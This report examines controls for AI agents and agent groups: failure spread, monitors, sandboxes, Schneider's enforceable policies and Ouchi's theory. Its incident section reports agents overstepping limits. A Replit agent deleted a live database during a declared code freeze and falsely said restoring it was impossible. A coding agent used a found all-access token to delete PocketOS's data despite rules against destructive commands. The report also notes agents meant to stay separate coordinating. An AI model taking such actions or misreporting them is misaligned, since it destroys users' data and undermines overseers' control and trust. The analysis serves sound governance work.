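Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 200 agents form 19,900. If an engineer needed ten minutes to check how the two agents in a pair might affect each other, checking every pair would take 7.5 hours for ten agents and more than 3,300 hours for 200.

The formula gives the maximum number of direct connections between pairs of agents. If 199 helpers communicate only with one lead agent, there are just 199 connections. But if all 200 agents share a memory, any of them can affect any other. The formula also leaves out problems that arise only when three or more agents interact.

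Anthropic tested group size by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew, because agents' changes often conflicted. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided most conflicts, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

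The number of pairs does not show how far a failure will spread. For that, *The CASE Framework* uses k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure causes k more, those cause k² more, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total, including the original failure, is:

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.5, one failure leads to an average of 2 failures in total, counting the first. If k is 0.8, the average is 5. If k is 1, the total has no finite limit, although in practice the failures would stop when someone intervened or no agents were left to affect. If the retailer's agents made 20 original errors a day, the daily total would average 40 at k = 0.5 and 100 at k = 0.8.

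Small reductions in k can therefore prevent many errors. If a check at each handover caught half of the errors that would otherwise spread, k would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the average total from 5 to about 1.7. *The CASE Framework* sets a target of k below 1 even under the heaviest load. This target is lenient, because a group with k = 0.95 would meet it even though its average total would be 20.

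Organisations have rarely measured k in real deployments. They would have to trace each failure to the one that caused it, which is difficult because the evidence may be spread over several agents' logs and some failures have no single cause. *The CASE Framework* suggests replaying recorded work through a copy of the whole group. The retailer could insert 100 known errors into such a copy and count the failures that follow directly from them. If there were 30, k would be about 0.3 for errors of that kind, but it might be higher during a sale.

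### Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran 1,000 agents at once to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove and some lemmas from an earlier proof, and assigned a lead agent to divide the work among the other 999. The agents finished the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them.

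Each agent worked in a sandbox on its own virtual machine, without internet access. Anthropic had earlier tried running 100 agents on one machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the larger experiment, the agents reached the model, a shared code repository and a shared database through a gateway. They claimed tasks and exchanged notes in the database, which could handle many agents writing at once.

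A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Each agent wrote its proofs on a separate branch of the code and submitted them to the main branch, where an automatic grader checked them.

Zhang and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and the task suited a large group unusually well. A proof checker can reject a wrong proof no matter how many agents believe it, so wrong proofs had little chance of spreading through the main branch. The retailer has no equivalent way to check a claim that a coat was torn.

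### Registers, isolation and circuit breakers

An organisation can manage connections between agents only if it knows about them. A register lists each agent, its owner, the agents it can instruct and the memory it shares. *The CASE Framework* recommends requiring teams to declare shared memory and other shared channels before deployment, and blocking any agent with an undeclared connection. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model that also records each delegation as a cryptographically verifiable link. The retailer's register might show that a marketing agent writes to the customer notes that the refund agent reads. A mistake in a marketing campaign could then lead to wrongful refunds.

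The retailer could then isolate groups of agents from one another by giving each group its own memory, budget and rate limits. Dividing 200 agents into 20 groups of 10 reduces the number of pairs of agents that could interact from 19,900 to 900. If the isolation holds, an error that spreads from agent to agent can reach at most 10 of them. But all 20 groups might accept the same forged photograph, and no group would notice a fraud ring that spread its claims across the groups. Isolation may also fail, and Anderson discusses incidents in which agents meant to work separately coordinated.

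A circuit breaker cuts a connection when too many failures pass through it. For example, the retailer could check each case the checking agent sends to the paying agent, and cut the connection if three or more in a batch of 20 fail. Clerks would handle new cases until someone found the cause. If 1% of cases normally failed, independently of each other, the breaker would trip by chance in about one batch in 1,000, or roughly every ten days at 2,000 cases a day. If the failure rate rose to 30%, it would trip in about 96% of batches.

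*The CASE Framework* recommends placing breakers where the register shows that failures would spread, rather than between departments. But a breaker trips only when a check detects a failure. If every agent relied on the false note about the carrier, the cases would look normal and the breaker would not trip.

### Old controls applied to connections

Most of these controls have a close equivalent for single agents or ordinary software.

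| Control for a group | Older control it resembles | What it inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Register of connections | Inventory of accounts and access rights | Who can instruct or influence whom |
| Handover check | Per-action authorisation and format checks | The task, the sender's authority and any missing facts |
| Isolation between groups | Sandbox | Traffic between one group and another |
| Labelled sources | Audit log | Who wrote an entry and on what evidence |
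| Circuit breaker | Rate limit and kill switch | How often work passed along a connection fails |

Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that organisations can extend least privilege, separation of duties and audit trails from people to agents. They see less precedent for failures that spread faster than people can react, or for one flaw that appears in every copy of an agent at once.

Inspecting connections does not reveal a flaw that all the copies share. The retailer could check all 45 connections in a group of ten agents and find nothing wrong, even though every agent would accept the same forgery. To find the flaw, it would have to test the group as a whole, for example by sending forged photographs through a test copy of the system and counting how many refunds it would pay.

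## Whether the controls differ in kind

Most controls for groups of agents, and many for single agents, resemble older controls. Some researchers and standards bodies argue that agents need new kinds of control, while others expect to adapt the controls they already have. This dispute is separate from whether controls differ in kind from each other, as locks and audits did before AI agents existed.

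### Four disciplines for four scales

*The CASE Framework* makes the broadest argument that the controls differ in kind. It mainly claims that organisations are wrong to govern agents with methods designed for predictable software, and that each of four scales needs its own discipline.

| Scale | Discipline | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory | The agent drifts away from its task |
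| A group of agents | Complex adaptive systems | One error sets off many others |
| People supervising agents | Cybernetics | People face more kinds of situation than they can handle |
| An organisation's whole fleet of agents | Reliability engineering | Quality declines or costs grow unnoticed |

Control theory deals with devices such as thermostats, which measure the temperature, compare it with a target and act on the difference. For an agent, the target is the user's intent, and the measurements come from logs and evaluations. The correction is a warning that goes back into the agent's planning. In simplified form, the equations are:

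next state = f(current state, action, disturbance)

action = π(estimated state, intent)

Here f describes how the task develops and π describes how the agent chooses what to do. A disturbance might be a broken tool or an attacker's message. The organisation therefore needs measurements that reveal when the agent is going wrong, and some way to bring it back to a safe state. For example, if a retailer never measures whether damage claims are true, no correction based on its measurements can stop its refund agent from paying false ones.

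Control theory gives organisations a useful checklist for AI agents, but not the guarantees it gives for heating systems. A heating engineer can work out how fast a room warms up and choose settings that keep the temperature steady, but nobody has a comparable formula for a language model at work. *The CASE Framework* says that its equations state conditions for good governance instead of deriving results, and that some of the quantities are hard to estimate.

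The argument about groups is stronger. *The CASE Framework* divides the risk of a group into parts:

group risk = sum of each agent's own risk + risk from pairs of agents + risk from larger combinations

Testing each agent alone, however strictly, measures only the first part. To measure the rest, an organisation has to look at how the agents affect each other. The two controls inspect different things, whether or not anyone calls the difference complex systems theory.

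### Familiar controls under new names

*The CASE Framework* also traces more than twenty controls to concepts from the four disciplines. Many of the controls are familiar. A budget cap becomes "reachable-set bounding" in control theory, and least privilege becomes "action-space restriction". The paper traces approval for risky actions to cybernetics, and separate credentials for each agent to reliability engineering.

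These assignments of controls to fields often look arbitrary. A mechanism for shutting down a misbehaving agent is called a circuit breaker under control theory and a kill switch under cybernetics. Budget limits appear under control theory for single agents and under complex systems for groups, but a $200 limit works the same way in both. "Gain scheduling", which makes checks stricter for riskier or less familiar tasks, is only a change of settings.

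A new vocabulary can still help engineers notice problems they might miss if they thought only about access rights. In control theory, windup happens when a controller keeps adding up an error it cannot correct, perhaps because a valve is already fully open, and then overreacts. *The CASE Framework* compares this to an agent that keeps a long record of refused attempts in its working text and retries more and more. The remedy is to trim that record.

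The four scales also overlap. In one hypothetical case, an agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records this conclusion in a shared store. Other agents act on it and lock many accounts, and staff receive thousands of alerts. *The CASE Framework* identifies a control at each scale that could interrupt this sequence, such as a wider review of uncertain conclusions or a label showing where the shared entry came from. If any one of these controls could prevent the harm, the disciplines are partly substitutes for one another.

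*The CASE Framework* draws one practical consequence from this overlap and calls it the zero-touch deployment paradox. Automating the release of new agents makes it easy to create more of them, which gives people more situations to supervise. If the variety of situations doubles while the number of staff stays the same, the tools that help staff must become twice as effective. Organisations therefore have a good reason to fund oversight and deployment together, but they need more oversight capacity, not necessarily a new kind of oversight.

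### Five questions that need separate answers

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that controls differ in kind because of what each one does. They ask five questions about an agent: whether the organisation knows it exists, what it is, whether it may take a particular action, what it did, and what it is made of. They argue that an organisation cannot answer any one of these questions with the controls it uses to answer the other four.

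For example, they argue that stricter identity checks, permission checks or activity records cannot replace discovery, the search for unregistered agents, because none of these controls can detect an agent that never presents itself.

The controls should also fail differently. A broken permission check should refuse every request, but a broken discovery system should not refuse any, since it is only meant to record what agents attempt. If the two were combined, a fault in record-keeping could stop all the agents' work.

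This is better evidence of difference than a list of disciplines, because it identifies harm that the other controls would miss. But much of it also applies to ordinary software. A permission check won't detect a forgotten script that uses an old key if the script never contacts the check. Organisations already needed to search for unknown programs, but agents make the search more urgent because so many people can create them.

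### Official guidance adapts existing controls

The first argument for continuity with existing controls is that many of the controls proposed for agents already have names. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (January 2026) compares six common proposals, namely logging, kill switches, sandboxing, rate limits, human approval and transparency requirements, with a framework of 37 principles for responsible AI. All six match controls already in the framework, so an organisation's task is to select from it.

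However, the framework's controls include "Agent Kill Switch" and "Agent tool allowlists and sandbox", which were evidently meant for agents. Their inclusion therefore does not show that controls designed for older software are enough. Stanford Law School also allows for more controls to be added if new capabilities outpace the existing ones.

NIST starts from SP 800-53, a much older catalogue of security and privacy controls. It is preparing overlays, which it describes as customised sets of controls for a particular technology or use. An overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, set their values and add guidance. Organisations do not have to use the overlays. For AI, NIST expects to use "methods similar to those required for any type of software".

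The controls may change little, judging by a draft outline that NIST (2026) prepared for discussion at a January workshop. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. In its summary table, NIST adapts 11 sample controls, including least privilege and system monitoring. It plans to add explanatory guidance to all 11 and recommend values for one, but marks no change to what any of them requires.

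Predictive systems produce forecasts and do not choose their own steps, so the outline is weak evidence about agents. The method also favours continuity with existing controls, because an overlay starts from a catalogue of them, although NIST asked reviewers to propose controls that the catalogue lacks. Cybersecurity Dive quotes an earlier NIST paper that describes AI systems as "predominantly software" but with different security challenges.

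As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses. It offers the January outline but no draft guidance for either. The outline puts the volume on agents last in the series, which NIST hopes to finish in 2027.

Singapore has moved faster. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a January announcement from the country's digital ministry, describes guidance for companies that builds on a general AI framework from 2020. The ministry calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The guidance itself, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by the Singaporean authority IMDA, had reached version 1.5 by 20 May. The quick revision doesn't settle whether the controls differ in kind. Nor does the link to the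 2020 framework, since a government can build on earlier principles and still add a new control.

### Treating agents like employees

Some advisers base controls for agents on how organisations manage people rather than software. Bain, a consulting firm, recommends treating each agent "like an employee", with its own identity, credentials and job description. It also says every action should be traceable to a person who authorised it and remains accountable for it.

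Bain uses the comparison mainly for identity and permissions. Elsewhere in the same brief, it describes agents as unlike anything organisations have governed before and warns that one can cause a catastrophe without exceeding its permissions. It recommends designing two further sets of controls separately, one for the computing resources an agent uses and one for the actions it takes. Bain recommends limiting how many steps an agent may take to finish a task, which companies would not normally do for an employee.

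Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, explains that organisations can turn some controls on employees into software, but not others. Separation of duties can become independent approval, and written procedures can become policies that a program enforces. Employees also hold back because of professional duty, concern for their careers or fear of punishment. Agents do not have these motives in the way people do, and organisations cannot assume that an agent will recognise an exceptional situation and stop.

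Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets, and prices suddenly start to swing. An experienced trader might make smaller trades without being told. Shajari proposes software that reduces the agent's authority when the test conditions no longer hold, even if the agent and the company's policy have not changed. The software gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. If the agent receives permission for an order under version 41 and its limit falls before the order leaves the queue, the version becomes 42 and the software rejects the order because its permission is out of date.

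Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker and does not claim the tests show that it prevents harm in other fields. The system is still access control, with evidence about the agent's testing as an extra input. It needs this extra information because human judgment is missing. Shajari acknowledges that changing permissions during use is an old idea.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

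Computer scientists have a more precise test of whether two controls differ than lists of names and disciplines, which cannot settle the question. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered a monitor that sees only a program's *run*, the sequence of steps it takes, and can only stop the program before a forbidden step. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions.

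| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Each run obeys or breaks the rule regardless of other runs | The rule holds for a set of runs if p(σ) is true for every run σ in it |
| Nothing that happens later can repair a violation | If p(τ) is false, p(τσ) is false for every σ |
| Every violation shows after a finite number of steps | If p(σ) is false, p(σ[..i]) is false for some i |

In the table, p(σ) is true if run σ is acceptable, τσ is the finite run τ followed by σ, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Rules that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. This is a narrow sense of "safety", so a safety property does not necessarily make an agent safe.

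Access rules and spending limits are both safety properties, because a monitor can detect a forbidden access as soon as the agent attempts it and an over-limit payment before it goes through. Monitors that enforce different rules differ mainly in the information they have to store.

| Rule | What the monitor has to remember |
|---|---|
| Only the refund agent may issue refunds | Current permissions |
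| No refund above $200 | Nothing about earlier refunds |
| No messages after reading a private file | Whether the agent has read one |
| No more than $90,000 a day | The total so far that day |
| No second refund for an order | Which orders have had one |

Schneider also showed that several such monitors working together enforce all of their rules, so one program could apply every rule in this table. Adding payment history to a plain permission so that it can catch duplicate refunds does not require a different theory of control.

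An AI classifier that blocks actions fits the same description if its only input is what the agent has done. It enforces the rule that the agent never takes an action the classifier would block. This rule may differ from the one the organisation wanted, so the classifier's error rates matter.

Stopping an agent cannot make it do something useful. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has been paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor could prevent every wrongful refund by blocking all refunds, but it could not ensure that the retailer pays the customers it owes.

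Even a deadline may not make a requirement enforceable. If the retailer has to pay within five days, a monitor can detect a missed payment on the sixth, but it cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe.

Schneider's result also depends on the monitor seeing every relevant step and on the program being unable to alter the monitor. A spending rule that covers refunds but not vouchers misses some of the spending. Access controls and sandboxes help to meet these conditions by blocking ways around the monitor and preventing the agent from tampering with it. They can also enforce rules of their own, but other controls depend on them too.

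Staging allows some tasks that a monitor limited to stopping the agent would have to block. Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts by recording a withdrawal and then a deposit, and the books have to balance even if the agent fails halfway. Such a monitor has to forbid the withdrawal, because the deposit might never follow, so no transfer can take place. With staging, the agent works on a copy of the books, and software waits for both entries and applies them together. An ordinary monitor can then check the pair as one step, but making the monitor stricter could not have combined the entries.

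Mathematical proofs also fall outside Schneider's class, because a proof covers every possible run of a program, including runs that never happen. A proof can therefore show that payment software will eventually pay every approved refund, a property that no monitor can enforce by stopping the software.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules apply to a set of runs as a whole. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes two response-time targets for a computer system. The first requires the average response time in every run to be under a second. The second requires only that the average over all runs be under a second, so a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. Checking the second target therefore requires looking at more than one run.

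If a new copy of the agent handles each refund complaint, one copy's record is too short to show whether the overall error rate is below 1%. The retailer can solve this by recording every copy's decisions in one log and measuring the error rate across it. A daily cap for many agents works in the same way, because it applies to their combined payments. This explains why many group controls look like older controls applied to many agents together.

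Secrecy is harder because it depends on runs that could have happened but did not. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. The rule is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The program satisfies this rule because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If someone removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret and breaks the rule, even though it could already output the secret before the change.

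Making a control stricter can therefore cause a leak. Suppose a stranger asks the retailer's agent about a woman's orders. The agent looks for her record and then gives the same refusal whether or not she is a customer, so the stranger learns nothing. The retailer then adds a monitor that ends the conversation if the agent opens another customer's record. The agent can only open a record that exists, so if the conversation ends suddenly, the stranger can tell that the woman is a customer.

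Schneider showed that ruling out more behaviour never breaks a safety property, though it may stop useful work. A lower spending cap can delay honest refunds, but it cannot cause the retailer to exceed the old cap. For secrecy, organisations usually enforce a stronger rule than they need, such as never letting the agent read the secret.

### Facts outside the record

Checking whether a customer deserved a refund is another kind of problem, because the records may not contain the answer. Suppose two customers have identical order histories and send identical photographs of a torn coat, but one photograph is a forgery. Any control that works only from these records must treat both customers the same way, regardless of its settings or how much memory it has.

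Only new evidence, such as an inspection of the returned coats, can distinguish them. Once a warehouse worker has recorded the result, a simple program can enforce "no payment before the coat passes inspection", which is an ordinary safety property. The new protection comes from the inspection, not from the payment rule, which is an old kind of control.

Whether human approval differs in kind from an automated check depends on the evidence available to the approver. A clerk who sees only the message and photograph has the same evidence as the automated check, but could learn something new by telephoning the customer or examining the coat.

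### Checking behaviour or checking results

Organisations faced a similar choice long before they had AI agents. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that an organisation can measure what people do or what they produce. Which of these it can do depends on how well it understands the work and how well it can measure the results.

| | The organisation understands the process | The organisation does not understand the process |
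|---|---|---|
| **It can measure results** | Moon landing: check either | Fashion shop: check results |
| **It cannot easily measure results** | Tin-can factory: check behaviour | Research laboratory: rely on selection and training |

In a tin-can factory, a manager who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows the cans will be good. Nobody can write down the right steps for choosing fashionable dresses, but a shop can measure a buyer's sales and leftover stock. Both methods were possible for the moon landings, but Ouchi expected managers to check every step because a single failure would be too serious.

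A research laboratory can do neither, since the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades. Instead, it chooses people carefully and relies on their professional training and shared values. Ouchi called this *clan* control.

Ouchi's main evidence was a company's parts division, where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year while about 1,400 ran the warehouse. He attributed the difference in staffing largely to competitive bids, which gave the buyers and their managers a simple measure of a good purchase. But warehouse staff also have to move the goods, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff (about 14%) than of the warehouse staff (about 11%), so the example illustrates Ouchi's theory better than it tests it.

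The theory fits several uses of agents. If a company sets the steps for a refund, it can check that the agent follows them. If an agent writes a mathematical proof, nobody needs to understand how it found the proof, because a proof checker can verify it. A change to a live medical database might need checks on both the agent's steps and the result, since waiting for a bad result could be too dangerous.

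More autonomy often moves work from the left side of Ouchi's table to the right, because when an agent chooses its own steps for days, the organisation knows less about which steps are correct. The organisation can still forbid particular actions, but forbidding more of them does not show that the rest of the work is good, so it has to measure results. If it cannot measure them, the work belongs in the same cell of the table as the research laboratory.

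Clan control transfers poorly to agents. The nearest equivalent is to choose a model that its developer has trained to behave well. Ouchi warned that clans cope badly with high turnover, and a developer can replace every copy of a model at once. Until an organisation can measure the results of a task, it may be safer to keep that task at an earlier stage of autonomy.

Ouchi's categories also depend on the size of the task. A refund is the result of handling one complaint, but only a step in a month's work to reduce repeat complaints. Even if the retailer checked every refund perfectly, it might still not know whether the month's work had helped.

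One of Ouchi's objections to close supervision matters less for software. He thought obvious monitoring made employees resentful and less committed, so they needed even more supervision. An organisation has no comparable reason to avoid recording everything an agent does, although the records cost money and may contain private information.

### The controls compared

| Control | What it inspects | When it decides | Harm that can remain |
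|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access management | The agent's identity and permissions | Before access | Harmful use of permitted access |
| Per-action authorisation | One action's details and any records the policy uses | Before each action | Permitted actions based on false information |
| Human approval | What the prompt shows and what the person finds out | Before an action or plan | Deception that this evidence cannot reveal |
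| Spending and volume limits | Amounts, counts and running totals | Before each payment or call | Harm within the limits or at almost no cost |
| Monitoring | Actions so far and sometimes the model's reasoning | During the work, before or after each action | Harm that looks normal, or happens before an alarm |
| Automated verification | The finished result against a stated requirement | After the work, preferably before release | Anything the requirement leaves out |
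| Sandboxing | Attempts to reach something outside | During the work | Wrong results and misuse of permitted connections |
| Staging, delays and backups | Planned or completed changes | Before changes take effect, or afterwards | Disclosures and mistakes that staff notice too late |
| Controls for groups | Connections, shared memory and combined totals | Before agents connect and while they work | Flaws that every copy shares |

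The difference between checking an agent's actions and checking its results holds under both Schneider's test and Ouchi's. Testing finished code or inspecting a returned coat provides evidence that a monitor cannot get from the agent's steps. This evidence is useful even when nobody knows what the right steps would have been, and tightening permissions or lowering a cap cannot replace it.

Permissions, per-action rules, spending caps and rate limits are alike on both tests. They all forbid some kind of behaviour, though they mostly need different records to do so, and an organisation still has to provide those records.

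Staging differs from simply stopping an agent on Schneider's test, but it is not a separate category in Ouchi's. Staging still matters under Ouchi's test because it reduces the harm a failure can do. An organisation that can discard bad work before it takes effect can wait for the result instead of supervising every step.

Secrecy rules differ from the other controls on both tests. They depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and a leak may not be visible in the agent's steps or its results. The most dependable protection is still an old one, using permissions to keep the secret from the agent, but it works only for tasks the agent can do without knowing the secret.

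## What is lost when earlier controls are stretched

Organisations often do not realise they have stretched a control until an agent causes damage. Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 left enough public evidence to work out which controls were in place and why they did not prevent the harm. The companies involved dispute some details.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only as instructions

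In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, an online platform for writing and running software, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system. SaaStr reports that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The warnings were only text for the model to read, and nothing checked the agent's commands against them. The agent also had direct access to the database.

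The database did not separate test work from live business either, because Replit apps then used a single database for both. SaaStr's team had not realised this. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him restoring it was impossible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). Replit then separated development databases from live ones, improved its restore feature and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr believes that separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that the planning mode is a real freeze.

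During the freeze, the agent did not need to change any data, so read-only access would have been enough if Replit had offered it. At other times, the agent had to write to the database to build the app, and any permission that allowed this also exposed the live records. Separate databases therefore protected those records while the work continued, which no permission setting could have done.

### PocketOS: a valid token with too much access

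On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

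The agent used an API token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's system checked the token, found it valid and carried out the request. This access control worked as designed. It had no information about the agent's task, so it could not detect that the task concerned only the test environment or that nobody had asked for a deletion. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway.

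Crane wrote that Railway's customers could not limit what a token does. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the website did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might have protected the live database, but this is less certain than the reply suggests. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a project token to one environment, but he mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that act for a user. If PocketOS needed its token to manage the live site's domains, even a token limited to the live environment might have been able to delete the database.

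A delay would have limited the harm more reliably. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Unable to undo the deletion, Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and extended the delay to the API, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

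Crane wants more than a delay and argues that destructive requests should need a confirmation that an agent cannot give, such as a reply to a text message. Someone still has to read the request carefully before approving it, whereas a delay works only if someone notices the deletion in time. People notice within minutes that a live database is gone, but they might not miss an old archive for months.

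### AWS: a role with broader permissions than expected

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, was disrupted in one region. The Financial Times later reported that the disruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Kiro had decided to delete and recreate a system. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, one of the Financial Times's unnamed sources said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

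Amazon rejects this explanation. It attributes the disruption to a misconfigured role and argues that any developer tool, or a person working manually, could have caused the same problem. It also says that no customers asked about the disruption, and denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

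According to Amazon, the permission system correctly applied a bad setting. It could check whether the role allowed a change, but not whether the engineer wanted it. A narrower role would have prevented the harm, so of the four cases, this one most clearly supports adjusting an old control.

Both explanations could be true, since the role could have made the deletion possible while the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon also did more than correct the role, and now requires peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

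### Amazon's shop: a person who followed bad advice

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see their account information for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon acknowledges that AI tools played a part in one incident, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

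The control here was human judgment. The agent had the least autonomy of any in these cases, since it only gave advice and a person decided what to do. The engineer apparently did not know that the advice came from an outdated page. If the advice had included its source and date, the engineer would have had a reason to check it. Testing the change on a copy of the system might have caught the mistake whatever its cause. A second person's approval would have helped only if that person knew the page was outdated.

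Amazon's account is again in dispute. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, although a senior manager had told staff to expect "controlled friction" when changing the most critical parts of the shop. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* covers the company's wider response.

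*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells security products for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. The count does not show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many agents worked without incident.

### The CASE paper's three studies

*The CASE Framework* examines public evidence more systematically, sorting 62 incidents, 22 tools and 35 company deployments by the same four scales it uses for its disciplines.

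| Scale | Incidents with a failure at this scale | Tools with full coverage | Average deployment score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A group of agents | 27% | 0% | 0.00 |
| People supervising agents | 69% | 36% | 0.23 |
| An organisation's whole fleet | 79% | 41% | 0.24 |

Of the 62 incidents, 51 (82%) involved failures at more than one scale. The paper concludes that controls from a single discipline are not enough. But the way it selected and sorted incidents makes a high figure likely. Missing monitoring and missing rollback both count as fleet-scale failures, and incidents contained by monitoring or rollback would probably not have become public.

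The paper also assigns each incident a main scale, the earliest at which proper controls would have stopped the harm. For 52 of the 62 incidents (84%), this was the single agent. By this classification, better controls on individual agents, such as least privilege and budget caps, would have prevented most of the incidents. This supports improving familiar controls at least as much as adding three more disciplines. The researchers had expected more incidents to originate in groups or in human supervision, and they report that this prediction failed.

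AI models did the initial sorting. Claude Opus 4.8 read each source with two differently worded sets of instructions, and fixed rules turned its answers into categories. GPT-5.6 then repeated the work independently. The two models agreed reasonably well on which incidents to include and on the main scale, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.643 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

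The two models agreed much less about which other scales were involved, and the 82% depends on those judgements. The average overlap between their lists was 0.173, where 0 means no scales in common and 1 means identical lists. Both models could still have found more than one scale in most incidents, so the 82% might still hold after a recount. The paper's claims about which failures tend to occur together are more doubtful. The first author settled the disagreements, which raised the number of incidents from 50 to 62.

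Since every incident had to fit one of the paper's own four categories, the study cannot test whether those are the right categories. A stronger test would be to have people who had never read the paper list the missing controls in each incident, then check whether their lists fell into the same four groups.

The study of tools is easier to accept. None of the 22 tools fully covered groups of agents, and only three did so partly, even though documentation of one relevant control was enough to count as full coverage. The sample does not include AWS's gateway, which can apply one limit to several agents. The researchers concede that tools and company controls may both be lacking because few companies run large groups of agents yet.

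All 35 deployments landed in the lowest of five bands, which covers scores below 0.25. The paper calculates each score from the results for the four scales:

score = 0.6 × lowest result + 0.4 × average result

Every deployment scored zero for group controls. Of the 35 deployments, 28 scored 0.25 on each of the other three scales, for an overall score of 0.075. Even a company that scored 0.75 on those three scales would score only 0.225 overall and stay in the lowest band. To earn 0.75, it would have to run every control on the paper's list across all its agents. A company with a single agent would also score zero for group controls, even though it does not need them. If the formula left groups out, 30 of the 35 deployments would move up a band.

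The study based these scores on case studies, company blogs, talks and job advertisements, and counted any control these sources did not mention as missing. Companies have little reason to describe their security in public. The study therefore shows that they publish very little about controls for groups, but not that they have none.

In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they assessed 30 public agent programs on a scale from zero to seven "stripes". Their rules require evidence from actual runs for any rating above two stripes, and they had only code and documentation, so no program could get more than two. Of the 18 programs that received a rating, 17 got one stripe. When they changed the evidence shown to their AI judges, 11 of 22 ratings stayed the same. They present the results as a trial of the scale, not as a verdict on the programs.

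### Surveys of what organisations have in place

The available surveys of companies have commercial sponsors and provide little information about particular controls. AWS, which sells AI services, commissioned a survey of European businesses from the research firm Strand Partners. More than half of the businesses used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly and 10% had a data governance strategy, according to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026). The questions covered AI in general, and these figures don't show whether companies enforce their written policies or whether those without one still restrict what their agents can access.

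AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and found that some of the organisations still use review processes built for six-month IT projects to approve work that takes days. Some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. Interviews like these can show why people avoid a control, but not how many do.

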